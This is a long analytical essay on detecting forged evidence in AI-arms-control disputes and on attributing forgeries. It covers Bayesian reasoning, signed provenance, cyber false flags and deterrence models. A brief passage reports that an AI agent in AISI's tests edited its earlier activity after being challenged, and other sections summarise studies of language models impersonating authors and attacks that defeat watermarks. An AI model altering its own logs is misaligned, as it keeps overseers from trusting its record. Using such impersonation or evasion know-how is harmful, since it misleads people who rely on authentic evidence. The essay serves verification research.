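Correct details are stronger evidence that a file is genuine when an outsider could not have known them. Suppose a file on a covert training run gives a data centre's address and its managers' names, both of which are on a company website. These details add little. If the file also records that one hall lost power for six hours on a certain night, and the grid operator's unpublished log confirms it, an outside forger becomes much less likely. However, a faction inside the accused state, or anyone with a source at the grid operator, might also know about the power cut.

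Genuine records for comparison are just as valuable, as the Niger case showed. The IAEA obtained them from Niger, one of the two governments under suspicion. A guilty state could doctor the records it supplies, so analysts should prefer copies that someone else has held since before the accusation. For example, a purchase order for AI chips should have a counterpart in the manufacturer's delivery records.

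The best evidence comes from observations that do not depend on whoever supplied the file. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses several. Inspectors can visit a data centre and count its chips. Monitors can track chips from the few factories that make them, which Scher and Thiergart expect to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Monitors could also measure power use, but Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to tell training from other work this way if a state were trying to hide it. Satellite images are easier to get than an inspection, but the IAEA, which relied on them during its four-year absence from Iraq, wrote that they were no substitute for going there.

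Some instruments can be tampered with. Under one proposal, AI chips would report their own location using a secret key stored on the chip. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. A forger with such a key could make chips appear to be at an innocent site, and the reading would seem to confirm the forged file.

### Signed provenance records

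Some photographs, videos and recordings now come with a signed record of their origin. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) describes how these records work. Software attaches a list of where the file came from, how it was edited and who was responsible for each step. The list includes a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, which changes if anyone alters them. The signer then signs the list with a private key.

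To check the file, an analyst recalculates its hash, compares the result with the hash in the signed record, and confirms that a trusted authority has vouched for the signer's public key. Forging a valid signature without the matching private key would take an unrealistic amount of computing. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry body, publishes an open standard for these records.

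A valid signature shows which key signed a file and that nobody has altered the file since, but it does not show that the content is true. A camera will sign a photograph of chips in a legal data centre, and a forger can then present it as a picture of a secret one. An official with a valid key can sign a false report, and a forger can steal a key. A faction that forges evidence inside a government may not need to steal one, because its members may already have the right to sign.

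Suppose analysts think there is a 30 per cent chance that a photograph really came from the camera named in its record. They run a check that passes 99 per cent of genuine records and 1 per cent of false ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 99. If the photograph passes, the chance that it came from that camera rises to about 98 per cent. The analysts still do not know where the camera was or what the chips in the picture were computing.

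A missing signature proves little, because a screenshot or an upload to social media can strip the signed record from a file, and a genuine informant may remove it to avoid being identified. Many AI image generators also hide a statistical signal, called a watermark, in their output. A watermark is good evidence that software produced the image, but its absence is much weaker evidence that the image is real, since Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva cite attacks that cut detection rates below 50 per cent.

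### Weighing three explanations

After analysts examine the file, they have to combine what they found with what they believed before it arrived. In an example with invented numbers, officials think before the file arrives that there is a 5 per cent chance that the rival state is training a prohibited model, a 3 per cent chance that it is innocent but a forger is trying to frame it, and a 92 per cent chance of neither.

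They then estimate how likely such a file would be to appear in each case. If there is a violation, the chance is 0.2, because the state would hide the project and most such projects would not leak. If there is an active forger, it is 0.9, because producing the file is the forger's aim. If there is neither, it is 0.005, which allows for rumours and honest errors.

In 10,000 situations like this one, suppose there were a violation in 500, and 100 of those produced a file. A forger would be active in another 300, and 270 of those would produce a file. Of the 9,200 with neither, 46 would produce one by mistake. Of the 416 files in total, 24 per cent would come from real violations, 65 per cent would be forgeries and 11 per cent would be mistakes.

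An analyst who never considers a forger counts only the 100 real violations and the 46 mistakes, and concludes that the chance of a violation is 68 per cent. Leaving out forgery nearly triples the estimate, even though the analyst has read the same file and made no arithmetic error.

Now the officials obtain an independent check, perhaps a satellite's heat measurements of the site. The probability of a positive result is 0.7 if there is a violation and 0.05 if the evidence is forged or mistaken. The check is therefore positive for 70 of the 100 real violations, about 14 of the forgeries and two of the mistakes. The table gives the probabilities, rounded to whole percentages.

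| Explanation | Before the file | After the file | File and positive check | File and negative check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 5% | 24% | 82% | 9% |
| Active forger | 3% | 65% | 16% | 78% |
| Neither | 92% | 11% | 3% | 13% |

The same check can therefore raise the probability of a violation to 82 per cent or lower it to 9. Neither result settles the matter, and how much certainty a government needs depends on what it plans to do (see the thresholds for acting).

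The calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a forger cannot affect the check. A forger might choose a site where new cooling equipment already makes the building look suspicious. If that raises the chance of a positive reading for a forgery from 0.05 to 0.5, a positive reading leaves the probability of a violation at only 34 per cent. Analysts should ask whether the suspicious feature was visible before the file was written, and prefer a measurement that nobody had taken by then.

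The example also treats the three explanations as mutually exclusive, although a forger may frame a state that is secretly cheating. If analysts prove that the file is a forgery, they should put the chance of a violation back near the 5 per cent they started with, rather than at zero, for the reason the IAEA gave about Iraq.

### Two reports from one source

The Niger claim seemed to have support from several sources. In November 2002 a French official told American diplomats that France believed Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. On 4 March 2003, the day after the IAEA gave the United States its finding, Washington learned that the French had based their assessment on the same documents. An exhibit published by the US Department of Justice shows that the CIA traced its own report of February 2002 to the papers that the journalist had brought to the embassy in Rome. The journalist,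 the French and the foreign service had all passed on the same forgeries.

The British claim is harder to judge. Prime Minister Tony Blair said that his government's evidence came from "separate intelligence", according to a 2004 Carnegie Endowment analysis. This appears to have concerned an alleged visit to Niger by Iraqi officials in 1999. Iraq told the IAEA that one of its officials had visited Niger and other African countries in February 1999, and that it thought the trip might have led to the reports.

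Evidence of the trip may well be independent of the forged papers, but it shows only that somebody travelled. It may also have made the forgeries more persuasive. CIA analysts had reports from 1999 about plans for the trip, and several noticed that the second report on the uranium deal matched those reports. A forger who knew about the visit could have written the papers to fit it.

In the worked example, suppose that an ally sends the accusing state a report of its own, which turns out to summarise the same file. The ally would have sent it whether the file was genuine, forged or mistaken, so the likelihood ratio is one and the probability of a violation stays at 24 per cent. If the ally has tested the file, the test results may add evidence.

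An analyst who mistakes the summary for a second, independent file will apply the same probabilities again. If the analyst ignored the possibility of forgery, the estimated probability of a violation rises from 68 to 99 per cent, although nobody has learned anything new. If the analyst allowed for forgery, the estimate wrongly falls to 8 per cent, because a forger is the most likely source of two such files.

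### How much depends on the forger's prior probability

The least reliable number in the example is the 3 per cent chance of an active forger, because there are no known cases from which to estimate it. The next table keeps the prior chance of a violation at 5 per cent and varies only the chance of an active forger.

| Prior chance of a forger | Violation, after the file | Violation, file and positive check | Violation, file and negative check |
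|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68% | 97% | 40% |
| 1% | 42% | 91% | 19% |
| 3% | 24% | 82% | 9% |
| 10% | 10% | 60% | 3% |
| 20% | 5% | 43% | 2% |

Even a 1 per cent chance of a forger sharply reduces the file's effect. If the chance is above about 21 per cent, the file lowers the estimated probability of a violation, because it is then much more likely to come from a forger than from a real leak. Officials would have reason to assume a higher chance of a forger during a crisis, or just before a negotiation that an outsider wants to stop. The Iranian exiles who made the false claim about Lavizan-3 may have believed it, but they made it during nuclear talks.

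The probability of a violation also depends on how likely a real one is to leak. If the accused state keeps secrets badly, so that 60 per cent of its violations would produce such a file rather than 20 per cent, finding the file means a 49 per cent probability of a violation rather than 24 per cent.

Officials could argue about these figures, and a forger would benefit if each faction chose the one that suited it. Which figure they choose matters less if they have a better check. Suppose the file names a site, and inspectors would report a training run there 95 per cent of the time if there was one and 1 per cent of the time if there wasn't. A positive inspection would then put the probability of a violation above 90 per cent, and a negative one would put it below 4 per cent, whether the prior chance of a forger is 1 per cent or 10 per cent.

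## Tracing a forgery to its maker

An inspection that finds no covert training run can prove a file false without showing who wrote it. More than twenty years after the IAEA exposed the Niger documents as forgeries, it is still unclear who ordered them. Their mistakes were little help in identifying the source, since almost any outsider might get a date or a minister's name wrong.

Attribution means establishing who made, passed on and ordered a forgery, with a stated degree of confidence. This is harder if the forger has planted clues to make investigators blame the wrong actor. Most evidence about planted clues comes from cyberattacks, because hackers have used them repeatedly and security companies have published their findings.

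### Maker, messenger and sponsor

Suppose a foreign intelligence service pays a hacker to fabricate a file about a secret data centre. The service never touches the file. An exile group believes it and gives it to the accusing state. Investigators who stop at the exiles will blame people the forger deceived. Even if they trace the file to the hacker, they will miss the government that wanted the quarrel unless they also find out who paid.

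The file mostly contains evidence about its maker. Evidence about the messenger comes from the record of who held the file and when, which officials should have kept from the first hour. A sponsor may leave no trace in either, so investigators have to look for payments, witnesses or intercepted conversations.

Uncertainty builds up along this chain. Suppose investigators are 90 per cent sure who made the file, 80 per cent sure that this person was working for a particular intelligence agency, and 80 per cent sure that, if so, the agency's government had approved the job. The chance that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 58 per cent, so a leader who blamed the government would be wrong about two times in five. Direct evidence against the government, such as a recorded order, would avoid this problem.

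### How much a clue is worth

The value of a clue depends on how often it would appear if somebody else had made the file. Suppose there are five equally likely suspects, including group A, and that if group A did not make the file, somebody imitating it did. Investigators find a feature in the file that appears in 60 per cent of group A's real work and 40 per cent of imitations. The likelihood ratio is 60/40, or 1.5, so the probability that group A made the file rises from 20 per cent to only 27 per cent.

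Another feature appears in only 30 per cent of group A's work but in 1 per cent of imitations, so its likelihood ratio is 30. Finding it raises the probability that group A made the forgery from 20 to 88 per cent. Investigators would need nine independent clues of the weaker kind to exceed 88 per cent. Such clues will rarely be independent, because a forger who copies one sample of group A's work copies many of its features.

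If the rarer feature is missing, the probability that group A made the forgery falls only from 20 to 15 per cent, because 70 per cent of the group's real work lacks it too.

The table gives the main kinds of evidence and how easily a forger could plant them.

| Evidence | What it may establish | Easier to plant | Harder to plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| File and code traces | Maker | Dates, language settings, copied code | Details that have to agree with how the file was really built |
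| Language | Maker | Favourite words, spelling, copied phrases | Habits that the imitator has not noticed |
| Servers and accounts | Maker or messenger | A rented server in another country | A long, consistent history of use by one owner |
| Payments | Sponsor | One payment from a front company | Older transactions that several banks can confirm |
| Chain of intermediaries | Messenger, perhaps sponsor | A courier with suspicious contacts | Matching accounts from people who have not compared notes |
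| Human sources | Sponsor | A paid or coached witness | Information the witness gave before the forgery appeared |
| Intercepted communications | Sponsor | A staged conversation on a line the speakers know is tapped | A conversation on a line they thought secure, recorded before the forgery appeared |

File traces are the easiest to collect and among the easiest to fake. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019) explains that computers automatically copy details of their settings into the files people create on them, and these can include a user's name, native language or organisation. Such details are good evidence only if the attackers left them by accident. In 2016 two researchers at the security company Kaspersky described attackers who had faked timestamps, left misleading words in their code and posed as groups that did not exist (IT Security Guru, *Threat actors master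 ‘False Flags’ tactics to deceive victims and security teams*, 2016).

Shared code is also weaker evidence than it looks. The Cipher Brief, a security and intelligence website, notes that attackers used the same disk-wiping tool against the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012 and Sony Pictures in 2014. Most analysts blame Iran for the first attack and North Korea for the second.

### Olympic Destroyer

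On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware disrupted the Games' internet, broadcast systems and website. Security companies named it Olympic Destroyer, and early suspicion fell on Russia, China and North Korea, according to Silicon UK's *Olympic Destroyer Malware Used False Flags*. On 14 February, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) reported that similarities in the code had produced many leads but no conclusion. It suggested that the odd mixture might be a sign of a false flag.

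The most persuasive clue pointed to Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea. Programs built with Microsoft's standard tools contain a hidden record, the Rich header, that lists the tools and components used to build them. The part of Olympic Destroyer that erased files had exactly the same Rich header as an earlier Lazarus program. Security Affairs quotes Kaspersky's finding that the header was a "100% match" with Lazarus and matched no other file the company had ever seen.

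Kaspersky's analysts reported on its research blog, Securelist, that somebody had copied the list from a Lazarus program. They found this by comparing the list with the program it was supposed to describe. According to the list, the makers had used Visual Studio 6, a set of programming tools from the 1990s. But the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist when those tools came out, and its start-up code came from the 2010 version. The 2010 tools would have produced a completely different list from the same code.

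The analysts found another version of the same component that somebody in France had uploaded to a virus-scanning service on the day of the attack. Its list looked genuine. Judging by its timestamp, the attackers built it about an hour and forty minutes after the malware hit hotels in Pyeongchang. They had also removed a 60-minute delay before the computers shut down. According to Securelist, they were probably in a hurry and forgot to add the fake list. That is plausible, although the timestamp could be false too.

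The episode shows how a perfect match can mislead. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, investigators find a fingerprint that is common in a group's real work and almost unknown elsewhere.

| Explanation | Before the match | Chance of a match if true | After the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| The suspected group made it | 20% | 60% | 75% |
| Somebody imitating the group made it | 10% | 40% | 25% |
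| Somebody with no connection made it | 70% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The fingerprint looks decisive because it almost rules out an unconnected attacker, but it barely helps to distinguish the group from an imitator. Before the match, the group was twice as likely as the imitator to be the forger, and afterwards it is three times as likely. An investigator who never considered an imitator would put the probability that the group was guilty at 99 per cent.

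Kaspersky's discovery discredited the most damaging clue against Lazarus but did not identify the real attacker, since anyone with a copy of the Lazarus program could have taken the list from it. The first accusation against Russia came from unnamed American officials, who by 25 February had told The Washington Post that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, was responsible, according to SiliconANGLE's *US intelligence officials point finger at Russia over Olympic hacking* (2018). They added that the attackers had used North Korean internet addresses as cover. South China Morning Post's *Russia ‘hacked the Olympics’* reports that the organisers of the Games confirmed a cyberattack but would not say whether Russia was behind it.

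The formal accusations came 32 months after the attack. On 15 October 2020 an American grand jury charged six GRU officers from one unit over Olympic Destroyer and other attacks, and four days later the British government blamed the same unit. Alston & Bird, an American law firm, notes that the indictment accuses the officers of designing the code to look like Lazarus's work.

The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) alleges that two of the officers wrote parts of Olympic Destroyer and that three others prepared or sent deceptive emails to people connected with the Olympics. The announcement does not name anyone who gave the order. The case against the Russian state rests on the officers' employment and on Russia's motive, since the Olympic authorities had barred Russian athletes from competing under their flag because of doping. Military officers probably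 don't sabotage an Olympic ceremony without permission, so the inference seems strong. But the announcement notes that the charges are only accusations.

It also does not explain how investigators traced a piece of malware to six named people. It acknowledges help from authorities in Ukraine, South Korea, New Zealand, Georgia and Britain, and from Google, Cisco, Facebook and Twitter. Some of the evidence therefore presumably came from records of accounts and servers, and an investigation of a forged accusation would need similar help.

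### Turla and the Iranian hackers

Hackers can also use another group's real tools and servers, which leaves no faked fingerprint to find. The best-known example involves Turla, a group that security researchers widely associate with Russia. In 2017 and 2018, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that Turla was using two hacking tools called Neuron and Nautilus. An advisory that the centre later prepared with the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2019) corrected the earlier account, reporting that the tools were very likely Iranian and that their makers almost certainly did not know Turla was using them.

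Investigators distinguished the maker from the user partly by the order of events. On some victims' computers, someone using an internet address linked to Iranian hackers installed a tool, and a server linked to Turla later connected to it. Turla also scanned more than 3,500 internet addresses in at least 35 countries for existing copies of an Iranian tool, which the tool's owner would have little reason to do.

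Connecting to the Iranian tools required secret cryptographic keys. Investigators would normally treat having these keys as strong evidence of owning the tools, but Turla had broken into the Iranian group's systems and stolen passwords, victim lists and program code.

RFE/RL reported that Turla's attacks would have looked Iranian to the victims and that the Russians were pretending to be Iranian. But the advisory describes the purpose as gaining access to more victims, and Turla may have welcomed the disguise without planning it. The victims could have blamed Iran either way, so investigators should not assume that a misleading trace was planted.

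The equivalent in an AI dispute would be a forged file sent from the real email account of an exile group or an allied official. The account's records would be authentic but would identify the wrong sender. Investigators would need to find out who controlled the account that day, for example by checking whether its activity was normal and whether its owner was using another device at the time.

### TV5Monde and the CyberCaliphate

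The simplest planted clue is a claim of responsibility. On 8 April 2015, hackers took 11 channels of the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air and seized its website and Facebook page. A group calling itself the CyberCaliphate said it had acted on behalf of the Islamic State and published what it claimed were details of French soldiers fighting the organisation. French authorities at first believed the attack was terrorism.

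In June the French magazine *L'Express* reported that investigators now suspected APT28, a hacking group linked to the Russian state. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russia Pegged for ‘Cyber Caliphate’ Attack on TV5Monde*, one reason was that somebody had typed the attackers' code on a Cyrillic keyboard during office hours in Moscow and St Petersburg. That is weak evidence by itself, since a forger can change a keyboard setting and work at unusual hours. It counted for more here because other traces already suggested Russia, and because the attackers had tried to look like Islamists, so planting false signs of Russian involvement as well would have been a lot of trouble.

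Ferguson (2015), of the security company Trend Micro, was more cautious in *TV5 Monde, Russia and the CyberCaliphate*. He agreed that APT28's malware had infected TV5Monde's network but found nothing that definitively linked it to the sabotage. He kept three explanations open and thought a false flag possible, though somewhat out of character for the group. His caution was reasonable, because several intruders can occupy one network, and finding one of them does not prove that it did the damage. Likewise, finding a foreign service's spyware on a computer that had once held a forged file would not prove that the service made the forgery.

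Motive did little to help identify the attacker at the time. TV5Monde's chief executive, Yves Bigot, said he did not have "the slightest idea" why Russians would attack his company (Washington Times, 2015). Russia denied involvement.

France officially blamed the GRU for the TV5Monde attack in April 2025, ten years after it happened. The French foreign ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025) mentions the attack in one sentence and gives no evidence about it, although the French cybersecurity agency published a report on APT28 the same day to help prevent further attacks. If the ministry is correct, investigators had suspected the right country within about two months of the attack.

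These cases probably make investigators look more successful than they are. As The Cipher Brief points out, a successful false flag never looks like one, and the blame stays with whoever was framed. The published record therefore contains the attempts that failed, and nobody knows how many others succeeded.

### Imitated writing and language models

Most evidence in a forged accusation would be documents and messages rather than malware, so investigators would also study the writer's use of language. An imitator usually copies the habits that are easy to see. In 2012 a British man, Jamie Starbuck, murdered his wife Debbie and then wrote emails in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, recount that forensic linguists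 detected the imitation because the couple used semicolons for different grammatical purposes.

Zeng and Nini then tested whether a language model could do better. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o samples of a person's writing and asked it to rewrite somebody else's text in that person's style. The samples were emails from the energy company Enron, text messages and tweets. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to a procedure in which the model first wrote a detailed guide to the person's writing habits. Finally, the researchers used six existing methods for checking authorship to estimate a likelihood ratio for each rewritten text, comparing how probable the text would be if the claimed author wrote it and if somebody else did.

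The imitations did not fool the methods. Some methods rejected them more accurately than they rejected genuine texts by other people, partly because the model's vocabulary was more varied than a person's. Zeng and Nini describe their attack as entry-level, and GPT-4o was already old when they published.

Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested six newer models in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* They chose 100 Amazon customers with unusually consistent styles, gave each model three reviews by one customer, and asked for a new review of a different kind of product. They counted an attempt as a success if the new review was as close to the originals as two real reviews by one person usually are.

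Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 32.5 per cent of attempts, while the other five models succeeded in 0 to 2.5 per cent. But Gemini did so largely by copying. With simple instructions, its reviews contained 743 sentences identical to ones in the samples, compared with 58 matches between two sets of real reviews by the same customers. Telling it not to copy made little difference. Investigators who had the original reviews could have spotted the copying at once, but they could not if the forger worked from stolen emails they had never seen.

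Skilled attackers may do much better. Gupta and Ishihara cite a 2025 study by Alperin and colleagues in which more elaborate attacks with freely available models impersonated an author in up to 78 per cent of attempts. They also found that consistent writers were easier to imitate. Official memos may be especially vulnerable, because officials follow templates and write much the same way each time. This is a guess, because product reviews are a poor guide to official memos.

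Language models may therefore be more useful for hiding the forger than for impersonating the victim. The attacks by Alperin and colleagues disguised a text's real author in up to 92 per cent of attempts. Starbuck's emails contained his own writing habits as well as his wife's, and linguists could compare these with his known writing. If a model writes every sentence, the text shows mostly the model's habits and lacks the grammatical mistakes that might reveal a foreign forger's native language.

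The model's habits may still be a lead. Gupta and Ishihara found that different models had recognisable vocabularies, and that a trained classifier could help to identify which model had written a text. If the forger used a commercial model, the company's records might identify the account. But nobody keeps such records for a model the forger runs on private computers, and a forger could also choose a model made in the country it wants to frame. If an AI system forged the file by itself, investigators would need logs that the system could not change. One agent in AISI's tests edited its earlier activity after somebody challenged it.

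Code should raise similar problems, since the same models write programs. A programmer's habits in naming and arranging things can help identify the author, but a program written by a model would probably lack most of them. It is unclear whether a model can also imitate a particular programmer well enough to fool an examiner. The Olympic Destroyer analysts relied on a contradiction between the program and its list of parts rather than on style, and that kind of test should still work as imitation tools improve.

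### Money, people and recorded conversations

A payment leaves records at two or more banks that a forger cannot easily change, but the forger can make a real payment from a misleading source, such as a company registered in the country it wants to blame. Investigators should therefore give more weight to a long series of payments that began before the forgery had any purpose than to a single transfer just before the file appeared. Even a real payment from a government to a forger does not show what the government was buying, because intelligence services pay many people who also sell to others.

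Investigators can trace the chain of intermediaries by asking each person who held the file where it came from, starting with whoever delivered it. Any of them may lie, and some will not know. A forger can also choose a courier because of the suspicion the courier will attract. Rocco Martino, who sold the Niger papers, claimed to have contacts that could by themselves support a case against Niger, Italy or France. The chain is better evidence if two people who have not spoken to each other describe the same handover, or if their copies differ in ways that show which came first.

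Human sources can explain what a sponsor intended, which no technical trace can, but they can also invent things. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The United States relied on his account before the 2003 invasion, and he later admitted that he had made it up. A forger might well supply a witness to support the fabricated file, or a second witness to blame somebody else. The date of the testimony matters most, because an informant who described the planned forgery before anybody had seen the file could not simply have been explaining it after the fact.

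An intercepted conversation in which officials discuss the forgery would be the strongest evidence of who ordered it. The reported meeting of UAE officials on the day before the Qatar hack is an example, if the report is accurate. But people who know that an enemy is listening can stage a conversation. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies broadcast radio traffic for an army group that did not exist, and German intelligence believed it was real. Voice-cloning software now also makes it easy to fake a recording, so an intelligence service that captured the conversation itself can be more confident that it is genuine than one that received the recording from an ally.

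### What other governments would need to see

Accusing the forger means accusing a state, and other governments have the same reasons to doubt that accusation. An article on Securelist distinguishes technical attribution, which identifies who was behind an attack, from legal attribution, which assesses whether anyone broke international law, and from the political decision to announce the finding. A government may be sure of the technical attribution and keep quiet, as France perhaps did for years. It may also announce more than its technicians have shown.

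A convincing finding would list the rival explanations and show how well each fits every important clue. Ferguson did a simple version of this for TV5Monde. Investigators can be more exact by giving two likelihood ratios, one for the suspect against an imitator and one for the suspect against everybody else. They may also need expertise beyond computing. *Cyber Attribution* (2020), an article based on interviews with British experts, recommends mixed teams and training technical staff in politics to help them recognise false flags.

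The finding also needs a stated level of confidence. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) is a useful but flawed model. The National Cyber Security Centre judged "with high confidence" that a GRU unit had "almost certainly (95%+)" carried out the attacks. In British usage, the percentage is how likely the judgement is to be true, and the confidence rating is how good the evidence is. But one sentence covers nine attacks, so a reader cannot tell whether the evidence for Olympic Destroyer is stronger or weaker than for the rest.

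Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva propose minimum probabilities for commanders deciding whether a photograph or recording is authentic: 95 per cent before using force in a populated area, 85 per cent in an uninhabited one, and 70 per cent before taking reversible, non-violent steps. They did not write these thresholds for identifying a forger, but the same arithmetic applies. A suspect who starts at 20 per cent needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 9 to reach 70 per cent, 23 to reach 85, and 76 to reach 95. The single strong clue described earlier, with a ratio of 30, would be enough to reach 85 per cent but not 95.

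Other governments will believe a finding more readily if they can check the evidence. Kaspersky is a Russian company, and in 2017 the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Kaspersky products over suspected ties to Russian intelligence. A sceptic could have dismissed the company's analysis of an attack that many people blamed on Russia. But Kaspersky published codes identifying the files, so rival researchers with copies could compare the list and the program. Nobody outside the US government could check what the anonymous officials told The Washington Post in February 2018, even if they were right.

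Publishing an intercepted call may alert the speakers to stop using that phone, and publishing a clue shows other forgers what to copy. If the feature that appeared in 1 per cent of imitations starts to appear in 20 per cent, its likelihood ratio falls from 30 to 1.5. Investigators could show the sensitive part to a few trusted experts from other countries and publish the rest, as long as the published part supports most of the conclusion.

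### An international body to identify forgers

Several people have proposed an independent organisation to investigate cyberattacks by states. In 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for one modelled on the IAEA, which would examine attacks and publish its evidence. The same year, researchers at RAND proposed a consortium of independent experts with no formal role for governments, so that no state could block a finding. Neither body exists. A similar organisation could investigate forged accusations about AI training, and its reports might persuade governments that don't trust the accusing state's intelligence agencies.

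Investigations of chemical weapons use in Syria suggest how governments might respond to attempts to identify a forger. In 2015 the UN Security Council set up a joint team with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to identify who had used the weapons. The team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, and in 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of its mandate. The next year the OPCW's members voted, over Russian opposition, to let the organisation identify culprits itself. A majority vote can evidently keep such investigations going despite a great power's objections. An AI training agreement between two rivals would have no such majority, and either could refuse to cooperate once the evidence began to implicate it or an ally.

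The investigators would also become targets. The US Department of Justice says that in April 2018 the GRU officers sent deceptive emails to people working on the OPCW's inquiry into the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England. A forger who got into an attribution body's computers could see whom it suspected and plant clues where they would do the most harm. Any resulting mistake would have the authority of an international finding and could be harder to correct than one government's.

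A central body also has less secret evidence than the large intelligence services, which may not share theirs. Some would rather have companies, universities and several governments investigate separately. Their agreement would be persuasive if they used different evidence, but less so if they all relied on one service's report, as happened with the accusation against the UAE over the Qatar hack.

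The most credible way to investigate a dispute between two AI powers might be a temporary team of experts from both states, plus others whom both accept. Each side would hold an identical copy of the original file, and any member who disagreed with the team could publish their reasons. If an expert from the accusing state concluded that an outsider had deceived that state's government, other countries would have good reason to believe it, because the conclusion would embarrass the expert's own side. The team would still need to work much faster than the investigators of Olympic Destroyer. Governments took 32 months to accuse Russia formally, and a covert training run could finish in far less time, so the two states would probably have to decide how to respond before they knew who the forger was.

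## Responding when the forger is not certain

Suppose inspectors visit the alleged site and find no covert training run. Investigators think a particular government forged the file but cannot prove it. The accusing state could punish the suspect, publish the forgery without naming anyone, keep quiet, or start by repairing relations with the accused state.

Punishing the suspect is the riskiest choice. If investigators are 60 per cent sure, there is a 40 per cent chance that they would punish an innocent government, and the forgery would then have caused a second dispute. Publishing the forgery warns other governments that received it, but also shows the forger which mistakes gave it away. Silence protects intelligence sources and lets investigators watch a suspect who thinks the forgery worked. But if investigators also say nothing to the state that the forgery accused, that state has no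 reason to end its own retaliation.

The accusing state can repair relations without knowing who the forger is, so it can lift its sanctions and explain itself while the investigation continues. But other potential forgers may notice that nobody has been punished.

### A model of deterrence with several suspects

In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) study how to deter attacks when the victim is unsure who is responsible. They had cyberattacks in mind. In their model, at most one of several possible attackers gets an opportunity to attack a single defender, and it chooses whether to do so. The defender then sees a signal, which stands for everything it knows about the incident, such as the servers involved and the style of the code. It decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

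An attacker gains *x* from attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender gains *y*, which is less than 1, from retaliating against the guilty attacker. If it retaliates against an innocent suspect, it gets *y* − 1, which is a loss. If β is the probability that a suspect is guilty, retaliating is worth *y* − (1 − β) on average, so the defender retaliates only when β is above 1 − *y*. If *y* is 0.25, the defender must be more than 75 per cent sure. An attacker attacks only if *x* is larger than the amount by which attacking raises its risk of retaliation.

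The defender can make three kinds of error. The table gives a cyber example of each from Baliga and colleagues and shows what the error would mean in an AI dispute.

| Error | Cyber example | About the training run | About the forger |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported a Russian hacking attempt that was really a test by hackers working for its Michigan branch | The accusing state believes in a run that never happened | Officials mistake a genuine leak for a forgery |
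| Detection failure | Iran blamed faulty parts and incompetence for damage that the Stuxnet worm did to its centrifuges | Nobody notices a real run | Officials believe a forged file |
| Misidentification | In 1998 the United States blamed Iraq for break-ins to military networks by three teenagers | A run took place, but officials blame the wrong state | Officials blame the wrong forger |

The 1998 mistake could have been serious. The break-ins seemed to come from Abu Dhabi, and the United States was preparing for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq. According to Baliga and colleagues, the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi before investigators traced the hackers to San Francisco and Israel.

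### How one aggressor shelters the others

The model's main result is that if one attacker becomes more aggressive, all the others do too. The defender blames the aggressive attacker for more of the incidents it cannot explain, so the others run less risk of being blamed.

Suppose that states B and C forge documents equally often, and that the accusing state punishes a suspect only when it is more than 75 per cent sure. One clue appears in 80 per cent of C's forgeries and 20 per cent of B's. A forged document with that clue is 80 per cent likely to be C's work, so C faces punishment. If B starts to forge twice as often, a forged document with the same clue is only 67 per cent likely to be C's work. C then escapes punishment without doing anything to hide its role, which gives it more reason to forge.

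But if C also doubles its forgeries, the probability returns to 80 per cent and the accusing state punishes C again. Suspicion depends on how active each attacker is relative to the others, which is why Baliga and colleagues find that the model has only one equilibrium.

*A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, an essay for a general audience by Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, criticises the American cyber strategy of 2018 for concentrating on China and Russia. A government that concentrates on two rivals makes it safer for everybody else to attack, and the additional attacks make it easier for the two rivals to hide their own. A government that blames every forgery on its main enemy's intelligence service would make the same mistake.

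### Why better evidence can weaken deterrence

Better detection can make matters worse if it finds attacks that the defender cannot attribute. Baliga and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which Israel or Saudi Arabia might attack Iran, which retaliates when it is more than 75 per cent sure who did it. Iran misses a third of each country's attacks. The Israeli attacks it detects all look Israeli, but half of the Saudi attacks it detects look Israeli and half look Saudi.

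In equilibrium, Israel takes 80 per cent of its opportunities to attack Iran, and Saudi Arabia takes 50 per cent. An attack that looks Israeli is 76 per cent likely to be Israeli, and one that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi. Iran retaliates in both cases.

Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but these attacks look Saudi. An attack that looks Saudi is now only 38 per cent likely to be Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating for such attacks. Saudi Arabia begins to attack at every opportunity. As a result, an attack that looks Israeli is only 62 per cent likely to be Israeli, and Iran stops retaliating for these attacks too. Soon both countries attack whenever they can, even though Iran detects more attacks than before.

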